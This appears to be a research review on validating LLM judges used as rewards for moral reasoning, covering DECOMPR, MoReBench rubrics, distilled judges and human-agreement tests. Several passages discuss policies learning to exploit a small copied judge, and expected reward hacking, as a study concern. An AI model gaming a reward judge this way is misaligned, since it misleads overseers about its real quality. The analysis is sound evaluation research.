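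Zheng and colleagues' method, DECOMPR, sets each traveller's weight before the judge sees any plan. A program scores how hard each traveller is to satisfy, based on strict requirements, softer preferences and conflicts with others, and gives harder-to-satisfy travellers more weight. The judge then scores each traveller's satisfaction separately. In their invented example, three travellers have weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and their satisfaction scores for a plan are 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights would give the plan 0.72, but DECOMPR's weights give it 0.55 because it serves the most demanding traveller badly.

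They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 6,000 queries, using GRPO and four different rewards. They tested it on 650 tasks with simulated travellers from *GroupTravelBench*, a benchmark by an overlapping team (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Fixed rules, not a judge, compute the results. Utility is the travellers' average score for satisfied and violated preferences, and fairness is the lowest score as a percentage of the highest.

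| Reward | Variance over rewordings, eight people | Utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 0.82 | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| DECOMPR | 0.75 | 7.07 | 49.82 |
| Before GRPO | – | 6.17 | 48.11 |

(The variances are Gemini's for medium and good plans. The one for DECOMPR applies its weights to Gemini's satisfaction scores.)

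DECOMPR was the only reward that improved both measures. But the rubric had about half the wording variance of the overall score and produced a policy that was no better, so lower noise alone doesn't explain the gain. DECOMPR also checks facts with tools and requirements with programs, and it limits the judge's most subjective criteria to a fifth of the weight, though no training run changed only the weights.

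Zheng and colleagues write that the advantage over the single overall score grows on harder tasks. That holds for fairness, where the lead rises from 2.7 percent on easy tasks to 11.2 percent on hard ones, but the lead in utility shrinks from 11.2 to 5.8 percent. They also leave out the benchmark's fourth measure, whether the plan is physically feasible. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, every model failed that measure on at least 88 percent of tasks.

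Fixed weights would remove one source of noise from a moral judge, but they would do so by deciding in advance how much each person counts, which people disagree about. A rule that favours whoever is hardest to satisfy may suit planning a holiday, but it would let the landlord gain weight by making more demands. A good answer may also point out someone the question never mentioned, such as a neighbour who depends on the tenant, and that person would get no weight if the weights were fixed from the question alone.

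## A judge checked against another model: training on MoReBench rubrics

Researchers can also have people write a judge's weights in advance, separately for each dilemma. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoReBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 rubric criteria for assessing a model's reasoning. They compared their judge's verdicts with those of human experts. Five months later, Zhang and colleagues turned the rubrics into a training reward. They used a much smaller model as the judge and checked it only against GPT-5.

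### What the rubrics reward

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point that a grader could mark yes or no. The expert gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert then revised the rubric. Fewer than one criterion in ten describes a fault, or about two per rubric.

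The experts had to keep the criteria neutral between moral theories and choose points that most good answers would include, whatever the answers' conclusions. In another article titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) note that the experts came mostly from Western countries.

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on to the summit for valuable medical research when a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 18 desirable criteria with a total weight of 45. An answer earns 3 points for stating a clear conclusion and 2 for noting that the team could lose its grant funding. It loses 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, and another 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct. The experts tried to avoid overlap between criteria, but a sentence that weighs Alex's safety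 against the lost research could meet at least two criteria worth 3 points each.

A separate set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories. The model has to reason within the given theory, and the rubric follows the same theory.

### How well the benchmark's judge matched the experts

To choose a judge, Chiu and colleagues took 100 dilemmas and had three models answer each in about 500 words. Two experts independently decided whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers picked one expert's verdicts at random as the standard and compared the resulting 7,176 verdicts with those of 20 candidate judges. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on "met" and "not met", so a judge can't do well by always answering "met".

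| Grader | Macro-F1 | Lowest in any category | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 77.85 | 77.46 | $156.12 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 77.18 | 76.29 | $1.91 |
| The other human expert | 74.94 | 72.87 | – |

(The categories are the three models that wrote the answers and the two roles, adviser and agent.)

They chose GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, because it was almost as good as GPT-5 and about 80 times cheaper. Both models agreed with the chosen expert slightly more than the other expert did, and GPT-5 judged its own answers about as accurately as the other models' answers. This judge was validated, unlike Singh's, but a macro-F1 of 77 still means it disagrees with the expert on roughly a fifth of the criteria.

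The experts may also have agreed with each other less than the paper suggests. Their reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is 0.75. If two graders say yes equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2, so a kappa of 0.75 implies a macro-F1 of about 87.5. The reported macro-F1 of 74.94 implies a kappa of about 0.50, so the two reported figures can't both be right if they describe the same verdicts.

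Chiu and colleagues report no comparison with experts for MoReBench-Theory. For the main benchmark, they tested whole scores on arguments written by experts. Six experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality arguments for 30 dilemmas, and five others wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the rubrics don't seem to favour one side of a dilemma. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary of the paper, the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but don't reliably separate medium quality from high.

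A score of 0.53 is low for arguments that experts wrote to the standard of a trained philosopher. In the main test, the final answers of 14 models averaged 72.3 out of 100. If both tests used the same scale, ordinary model answers scored well above the experts' arguments. Length may explain part of this, because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. The benchmark has a second score that corrects for length. But Claude Sonnet 4's answers scored 63.4 with an average of only about 2,070 characters, which is usually fewer than 500 words. The rubrics may favour answers that mention many considerations over those that develop a few.

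### The reward formula

Zhang and colleagues use a reward equal to the share of desirable weight an answer earns minus the share of fault weight it incurs. This reward can rank answers differently from the benchmark's own score. The landlord's rubric gives 3 points for considering the child's health, 2 for considering the landlord's finances and 1 for a concrete step. Suppose its only fault is going off topic, with a weight of −1. One answer meets all three desirable criteria but includes an irrelevant anecdote. Another considers only the landlord's finances and stays on topic.

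| Answer | Reward for training | Benchmark's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with an anecdote | 6/6 − 1/1 = 0 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Finances only | 2/6 − 0/1 = 0.33 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The benchmark's score is in effect the share of the total weight that an answer earns by meeting desirable criteria and avoiding faults. It ranks the complete answer first, while the training reward ranks it second. In the Himalayan rubric, committing one of the two faults lowers the training reward by 0.5, as much as missing half the desirable criteria by weight. The same fault would lower the benchmark's score as much as missing one desirable criterion of weight 3.

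The formula also magnifies the judge's mistakes about faults. If the judge wrongly marks a perfect answer to the landlord as off topic, the reward drops from 1 to 0. If a rubric lists no faults, the second fraction is zero divided by zero, a case that Zhang and colleagues don't discuss.

### A small copy of GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues considered GPT-5 too slow and expensive to score every answer during training. They had GPT-5 grade answers from several models against the rubrics, then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, to reproduce the grades. On validation data, the trained model scored 87.07 percent against GPT-5's grades on MoReBench-Public (the half of the benchmark open to other researchers) and 69.21 percent on MoReBench-Theory. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether these figures are shares of matching verdicts or F1 scores.

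If the figures are shares of matching verdicts, the one for Theory is poor. In tests by Chiu and colleagues, models' final answers met the desirable criteria and avoided the faults that carry about 74 percent of the weight in Theory rubrics. On answers like those, a judge that credited every desirable criterion and never found a fault would agree with the benchmark's judge about three quarters of the time, without reading the answers. The validation answers may have been weaker, which would lower that agreement. The figure for Public is clearly higher than such a judge would reach on similar answers.

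Zhang and colleagues may not have needed the copy. They write that the benchmark's judge was GPT-5, but it was GPT-oss-120b. At the prices in the benchmark paper, grading eight answers to each of the 500 public dilemmas would cost about $2,000 with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and about $25 with GPT-oss-120b. Training takes many such passes, and a small local judge is also faster. But GPT-oss-120b, which researchers had tested against human experts, was affordable at least for grading the finished models.

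Their description of MoReBench-Theory also wrongly lists care ethics and justice as fairness among the five theories. The benchmark instead includes contractualism and contractarianism, two theories based on agreement between people.

### What training achieved, and which judge measured it

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with five algorithms. Four are designed to maximise the reward: PPO; GRPO; REINFORCE++, which normalises advantages across the whole batch and needs no value model; and DAPO, a version of GRPO that changes the clipping limits and skips prompts whose answers all get the same reward. The fifth, FlowRL, trains the model to produce answers with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), so that it keeps producing a range of good answers. If β is 10, for instance, an answer with a reward of 0.8 should appear about 2.7 times as often as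 one with 0.7.

These are the average scores over eight answers per dilemma:

| Algorithm | Qwen, Public | Qwen, Theory | Llama, Public | Llama, Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

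The paper doesn't say which judge produced these scores. It was probably the small copy, since Zhang and colleagues introduce it as the model that "evaluates responses based on detailed rubrics" and mention no separate judge for testing. If so, the table mainly shows that training raised the score it was designed to raise. Qwen's rise from 0.37 to 0.67 with DAPO could reflect better moral reasoning, longer answers that include more considerations, or wording that earns credit from the copy but wouldn't from GPT-5. Policies can learn to exploit such copies, and the algorithm that raises the score most may simply be the best at exploiting the copy.

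The paper doesn't report answer length, which would help to separate these explanations, and the reward doesn't correct for it. The paper also doesn't explain how the dilemmas were divided between training and testing. If the policies trained on the test dilemmas, they could have learned which considerations each rubric rewards. The gains on Theory are about as large as those on Public, although the judge was much less accurate on Theory.

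Regrading the answers with GPT-oss-120b as a test would have cost less than $40 at the benchmark paper's prices. The test would have required about 138,000 verdicts, covering one answer to each of 500 dilemmas from each of two untrained and ten trained models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't need algorithms that preserve diversity, because FlowRL had no clear advantage over the others. DAPO beat FlowRL in every column of the results table, but FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column. The scores of the four reward-maximising algorithms also differ more from each other than DAPO's do from FlowRL's. With one score per algorithm and no margins of error, the table is weak evidence for comparing reward-maximising algorithms with diversity-preserving ones.

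The average score over eight answers also doesn't measure diversity. Like the score of a single answer, it estimates how good a typical answer is, but with less noise. Eight copies of one good answer would score as well as eight different answers of the same quality. A test of whether FlowRL achieves its purpose would count the distinct good answers each policy gives.

### Do good moral answers resemble each other?

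Zhang and colleagues' second argument is based on the answers themselves. They took 500 high-reward answers per question from MoReBench-Public and from MATH-500, and used a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then plotted these in two dimensions with t-SNE. In the six cases they show, the mathematical answers form several separate clusters, while the moral answers gather in one region. They infer that good moral answers are more alike than good solutions to a mathematics problem.

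The maps are weak evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they chose the six cases, and they give no numerical measure of how far apart the answers are. Distances on a t-SNE map can mislead because the method is designed to keep neighbours together and distorts larger gaps. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts off text after the first 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. If Zhang and colleagues kept this setting, two long answers that opened with the same summary of the dilemma but ended with opposite advice could appear at almost the same spot.

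A closer reading of the answers to one dilemma supports their claim better. A fashion blogger has to decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers, two from each of three trained policies, all describe the situation, list the pros and cons of both options, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand. However, this similarity could be a product of training, because the policies had all trained on the same kind of reward.

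The rubric could also make the high-scoring answers similar. A mathematics reward checks only the final result, so a solution can use any method that reaches it. A MoReBench rubric checks for about 20 points, which the experts chose because most good answers would include them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers therefore selects those that mention the same points. A penalty for calling one option universally correct, like the one in the Himalayan rubric, would push answers further towards a compromise. An original argument that develops a single consideration in depth would score badly, so it would not appear on the map of high-scoring answers.

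The experts' arguments for opposite conclusions scored about the same, which suggests that the rubrics don't demand a particular conclusion. But those arguments scored only around 0.54 on the benchmark's scale, so they might not count as high-reward answers. The small judge may further narrow the range of high-reward answers if it recognises points more easily when they're made in stock phrases common in its training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds for the current way of constructing rewards. To separate the judge's effect from the rubric's, they could have people grade varied answers and map the highest-scoring ones.

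### From the experts to the policy

Between the experts' moral judgment and the policy's reward there are several steps, and each can add errors that the next step passes on.

| Step | Evidence that it works | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write a rubric | A second expert revises it, and arguments for opposite conclusions score alike | Whether other experts would choose the same points |
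| GPT-5 applies the rubric | Macro-F1 of 77.85 against an expert | Theory rubrics, and answers from small models |
| The small judge copies GPT-5 | 87.07 percent agreement on Public, 69.21 on Theory | The policy's own answers as it trains |
| The policy learns from the small judge | Its scores rise | Whether people find its reasoning better |

The evidence for GPT-5 comes from its high-effort setting. At minimal effort its macro-F1 was 76.01, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which setting they used.

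The agreement figures can't establish how often the small judge agrees with people, which would have to be measured directly. If GPT-5 matches an expert's verdict on 80 percent of the criteria, and the small judge matches GPT-5's on 87 percent, then the small judge matches the expert on about 72 percent, provided the two models' errors are independent (0.80 × 0.87, plus 0.20 × 0.13 for the cases where two errors cancel out). If the errors aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 67 to 93 percent. With the lower agreement on Theory, the same calculations give about 62 percent, with a range of 49 to 89 percent.

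Even high agreement on single criteria is weak evidence that the judge ranks similar answers correctly, which GRPO depends on. Suppose a rubric has 21 equally weighted criteria, all of which reward desirable features, and the judge errs on each independently at the rate the small judge disagreed with GPT-5. The table shows how often the judge would rank the better of two answers first and how often it would reverse them. In the remaining cases, the two answers tie.

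| Extra criteria the better answer meets | Public: right order | Public: reversed | Theory: right order | Theory: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 38% |
| 2 | 67% | 18% | 54% | 34% |
| 6 | 97% | 1% | 73% | 17% |

With 87 percent agreement, the judge almost always puts two answers in the same order as GPT-5 would when they differ by six criteria, but does so only slightly more than half the time when they differ by one. Experts may not agree with GPT-5's order. The table also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't. The judge's order is therefore more reliable than the table suggests when both answers share an error, and less reliable when the judge responds to a difference in style.

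The validation answers came from several models, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the answers' styles and stances. During training, the judge compares one policy's answers to the same prompt. These are likely to differ less, especially once the policy has settled on a template like the one in the blogger's case. Neither team asked people to rank such answers.

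## Comparing a moral judge with people who disagree

Before asking people to check a moral judge, a researcher has to decide what they should rate. Suppose an answer tells a landlord to evict a tenant because the contract allows it, and never mentions the tenant's sick child. People could rate the answer's verdict. They could rate its reasoning, which many would call poor even if they would also evict. Or they could rate whether it follows a stated ethical framework, which it might do perfectly if the framework is a strict ethics of keeping agreements.

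A judge can be valid for one of these targets and invalid for the others. Singh's judge scored framework alignment and reasoning quality together, so even if people had agreed with its total score, we wouldn't know which part they agreed with. The targets also need different raters. Anyone can have a view on the verdict, so the result depends on whom the researcher asks. Rating conformity to a framework takes specialists, but they don't have to accept the framework, since a utilitarian philosopher can tell whether an answer applies Kant correctly.

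*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. Nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is true, but its supporters and critics can both recognise a serious objection to it. In a test of the paper's ratings, raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was true still gave the critique similar scores for strength, at least after discussing it.

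### Whose judgments, and of which answers

Experts notice mistakes that other people miss, but they are a small and unusual group. A judge that agrees with MoReBench's mostly Western experts may not agree with people elsewhere. A researcher can recruit several groups and report the judge's agreement with each, which is more informative than a single average across people with different views.

The answers should come from the policy at several stages of training, with several answers to each dilemma, because those are the answers the judge has to tell apart.

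Such a study is feasible. With three raters from each of three groups, 100 answers would need 900 ratings. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short argument, so the whole set would take roughly 75 to 225 hours.

The standard for a moral judge is how often people agree with each other on the same answers. If two experts agree on 75 percent of them, a judge that agrees with an expert on 74 percent does about as well as another expert would. The same 74 percent would be poor if the experts agreed on 95 percent.

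### Measuring agreement

Suppose people and two judges score ten answers to the landlord from 0 to 4.

| | Eight ordinary answers | Best answer | Worst answer | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 1 | | | |
| Judge A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 80% | 0 | undefined |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0% | −0.09 | 1 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from both. Judge A reaches 80 percent without reading anything, because most answers deserve a 3. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

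kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge's scores would match people's if each set of scores were shuffled at random. For Judge A that is also 80 percent, so its kappa is 0. Rank correlation compares only the order of the answers, and runs from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Judge A doesn't order the answers at all. Judge B is always one point too strict, so its scores never match people's, but it puts the answers in exactly the same order as people do.

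Judge B's scores work as well as the people's scores for GRPO, but Judge A's scores give the policy no training signal. Judge B's strictness would matter only if someone used its scores to decide whether an answer was good enough. The rank correlation should also be calculated among answers to the same prompt. Across all prompts, it can be high merely because the judge gives higher scores on dilemmas that usually get good answers.

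Real judges can have Judge A's problem. Cooper and colleagues had people score critiques of arguments from 0 to 1 and compared models' scores with theirs. Giving every critique the average score, a little over 0.3, produced a smaller mean squared error than all but a few of the leading models of September 2025 did.

They therefore prefer to compare critiques of the same argument in pairs. A model that puts a pair in the wrong order receives a penalty equal to the difference between the two human scores, so reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.8, while reversing critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds 0.02. A tie adds half the difference. The ranking error is the average of these penalties. Random guessing had a ranking error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had one of 0.080.

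### A judge trained mostly on one person's ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) used this error to test a judge trained on expert ratings. Conceptual reasoning here means reasoning about questions that have no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one. The data cover ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The post gives no separate result for ethics, so it is only indirect evidence about moral judges.

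In one item, the argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the first premise is only about what she believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, gave it 0.9.

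The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The critique's score is the average of these digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 60 percent on 7 and 40 percent on 8, the score is 7.4. Averaging avoids sampling noise and makes ties rare, both of which would help in a reward.

In a small preliminary test, the untrained model had an error of 0.108 when rating this way, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.050 with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. Fine-tuning reduced the error on held-out critiques in every split and closed about half the gap to Opus. The method can probably do better. On one split, with only 262 critiques to learn from, three passes through the training data lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.076,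 and twelve passes lowered it to 0.053.

Most of the gain came from scoring bad critiques more accurately. On one test set, the untrained model scored 29 percent of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10 percent of equally bad human-written ones. After training, it scored none of the model-written ones that high. A policy's answers are all model-written, so the untrained model's tendency to overrate fluent but bad text would have been a serious problem in a reward. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it doesn't depend purely on exact wording, though it may depend on cues that survive paraphrase.

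The ratings come from a dataset called LMCA, which *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) credits to Cooper and colleagues. That paper counts 763 human-written critiques, while Cooper and colleagues describe 951 critiques, about half of them written by models. The dataset has evidently had more than one release, and *Character Training* doesn't specify which one it used. In the release Cooper and colleagues describe, six people gave 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper gave 946 of them, covering all but five of the critiques.

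The others agreed with her fairly well. The measure of disagreement combines all the rated qualities and is 0 for identical ratings. By this measure, three colleagues differed from her first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on the critiques they had in common with her. GPT-5 differed from her by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques. But four of the six raters are authors of the dataset paper, and people who work together may share assumptions that outsiders don't.

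The judge is nearly always compared with one person's ratings, so it can lower its error by learning either what makes a critique good or what that person likes. If a second person has rated the same held-out critiques, the researchers could check whether fine-tuning also brought the judge closer to that person's ratings. They haven't yet used the judge as a reward, and they expect reward hacking when they do.

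### Rubrics that models write

A low score against human standards can also result from flaws in the standards. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue this about MoReBench in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, where good models' answers score only about 60 to 75 percent on the benchmark. They divide moral reasoning into four abilities: noticing the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing.

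Zhu and Lazar first asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had. GPT-oss-120b, the benchmark's usual judge, checked whether each model's rubric covered each of the experts' criteria. Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0 percent of the experts' content, although its ordinary answers scored 70.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models have the first two abilities. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6 percent. Either small models can identify nearly everything the experts listed, or the judge gives too much credit to rubrics that name a topic in general terms. Checking the experts' criteria against rubrics written for a different dilemma would show how much credit the judge gives to general points.

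Zhu and Lazar also matched expert criteria with model-written ones that make nearly the same point, and had the judge apply both to the same answers. In 5,181 pairs, the answers met 81.4 percent of the expert criteria and 89.4 percent of the models' criteria. In one pair, about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, the expert's criterion was whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small room is "suitable and humane", and the model's was whether it considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life suits the dog. The same answer failed the first and met the second. A rubric judge's score therefore depends on the wording of the criteria, even when the judge applies them correctly.

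Finally, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare all 11,450 expert criteria with MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced, and the two models changed 44 percent of the criteria. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The rise is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it looks, since a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. The new rubrics also distinguish less between models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 89.0 on them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. On the rewritten criteria alone, the five models that Zhu and Lazar examined score 94 to 97 percent. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, GRPO has almost no differences in score to learn from, so a fairer rubric could make a worse reward.

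Models also made every decision about which expert criteria were faulty. Three different models rated the experts as following the rule least often, but nobody asked the experts whether they accepted the rewrites. People also didn't answer the dilemmas in the same format as the models, so Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that we can't tell whether 60 percent is below, at or above human level. But the experts' own arguments also scored low on these rubrics, so 60 percent isn't necessarily a poor result.

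The third and fourth abilities are harder to test this way. An answer can meet a criterion by mentioning a consideration without weighing it. Zhu and Lazar also say that rubrics cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the weighing.

### Comparing the judge with each rater in turn

When raters disagree, a researcher can ask whether the judge fits in with the group as well as a typical member does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this into a procedure for at least three raters and about 50 to 100 items:

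1. Leave out one rater. On each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
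4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two experts call an answer sound, a third calls it flawed, and the judge calls it sound. If the third expert is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining experts and the third expert agrees with neither, so the judge wins. If the first expert is left out, the judge and the first expert each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie. The allowance lets a judge pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts.

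Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with older models such as GPT-4o. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. None of the datasets concerns moral reasoning. The closest contains ratings of the emotional support that models gave to queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities rated.

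The test needs the same people to rate many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one at random with the judge's rating, and measures how much agreement changes, repeating this over many random samples of the items. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. By default, a judge passes if it is clear that disagreement has risen by less than a tenth.

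On Scruples, a set of moral judgments, people's agreement with each other was only 0.38. Disagreement was therefore 0.62, and a judge could lower agreement by about 0.06 and still pass. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.45, while Qwen3-14B lowered it to 0.10. On a persuasion dataset, where people's agreement was 0.31, all 11 judges failed, lowering it to 0.18 or less. A model could therefore fail as a judge of moral arguments even if people agree with its moral verdicts.

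Passing the test is meaningless when human agreement is very low. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

Both tests favour judges that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for their test gives the majority's rating, or the average rating if the scale is continuous. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views, judges that followed the larger group usually passed, and judges that followed the smaller one rarely did if the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test separately within each group. If nobody knows which group a rater belongs to, a stricter version can be used that also fails a judge that makes the ratings much more uniform than people's, since such a judge would hide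 the differences between people.

### When one person accepts two ratings

These tests assume that each rater has one answer, but a person may find both "sound" and "flawed" reasonable descriptions of the eviction answer, depending on what "sound" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing such a person to choose loses information. If half the raters choose each option, they may hold two firm, opposed views, or they may all find both options reasonable and pick one at random. The paper proves that the choices can't distinguish these cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options fit.

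Its remedy is to let people tick every rating they find reasonable. Suppose four of ten raters tick only "sound", three tick only "flawed", and three tick both. Then 70 percent accept "sound" and 60 percent accept "flawed". The judge fills in the same form several times, and the researcher adds up the squared gaps between its shares and people's:

| Judge | Accepts "sound" | Accepts "flawed" | Squared error |
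|---|---|---|---|
| Always ticks only "sound" | 100% | 0% | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 |
| Always ticks both | 100% | 100% | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 |

The second judge is closer to the raters, but forcing the raters and judges to choose between "sound" and "flawed" could reverse that result. If the three undecided people chose "sound", the raters would favor it by seven to three, and the first judge would match the majority. The second judge might choose "flawed" and appear to be wrong.

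Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, none of them moral. For toxic language, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice. Judged by which ratings people would accept, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions about which texts to filter out matched people's 30 percent less well. Guerdan and colleagues calculated which ratings people would have accepted under a range of assumptions instead of asking them to tick several, so the study shows how badly forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as theirs as long as fewer than about 20 to 30 percent of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one.

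A moral study could easily exceed that level, since two conclusions about a dilemma can both be reasonable. The simplest precaution is to give raters a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it. A researcher who already has forced-choice ratings can ask people to rate about 100 items with and without the "maybe" option, then use the results to correct the rest.

### When people may be wrong

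All of these methods use human judgment as the standard, and there is a good argument for this. Nobody has another way to measure the quality of moral reasoning, and if a judge may overrule people, nobody can tell its errors from insights. Models do make such errors. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed models' verdicts by retelling stories, and Zhu and Lazar cite research in which models showed stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions.

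The opposing view is that agreement with people can't be the final standard because people can agree on something wrong. When most people accepted slavery, a judge that matched them would have passed every test described here. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that any test that relies on human ratings is limited by biases the raters and the judge share. A second objection is that people's moral views differ, so there may be no single view for a judge to match. Ratings by group and forms that allow several answers largely answer this objection, but they don't help with a bias that everyone shares.

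When a judge disagrees with human raters, one sign that it may be right is that the raters move towards its ratings when they reconsider. Cooper and colleagues had several people rate 52 critiques, discuss them for seven or eight hours, and revise their ratings only if they were given good reasons, not just because others disagreed. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, but by only 0.077 after she rechecked most of them before the discussion. First ratings therefore contain errors that the rater would correct herself.

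GPT-5's apparent error also shrank when the standard improved. It differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.206 but from the group's final average by 0.169, nearly a fifth less. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.03, and an average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's anyway.

A moral study could test this. Where the judge and the raters disagree, the researcher could show the raters the judge's reason without naming its source, and ask them to rate the answer again. Some raters would need to see an equally fluent bad reason, because good writing alone might persuade people. If raters changed their minds much more often for the judge's reasons than for the bad ones, that would be evidence that the judge had noticed something they had missed. Zhu and Lazar's rewritten criteria would suit such a test, because the experts had already accepted the rule that the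 models applied to them.

Some parts of moral reasoning can also be right or wrong regardless of how many raters agree. An answer may include an invented fact about the tenant, contradict itself, or give a reason that doesn't support its recommendation. The mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs would still be a mistake even if most raters had missed it. A judge can show that such an error exists by pointing to the sentence at fault.

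The remaining disagreements are about how much weight to give each consideration, such as the child's health or the landlord's mortgage. If people still disagree after checking the facts and hearing each other's reasons, more ratings will show how many people share the judge's weighting, but not whether it is correct.

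## A judge that agrees with people and a policy whose moral judgment does not improve

A judge can agree with people about arguments and still fail to improve a policy's moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind found this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026). They rewarded a small model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, on the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. Training made the policy firmer and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve, and its accuracy fell on one test.

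### Dilemmas from four novels

The dilemmas come from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Gemma-4 31B, an open Google model with about 31 billion parameters, read the novels in chunks and wrote each dilemma in both prose and logic. The logical version has two duties and a premise describing the situation. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then tested whether each duty was compatible with the premise on its own but the two together were not. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

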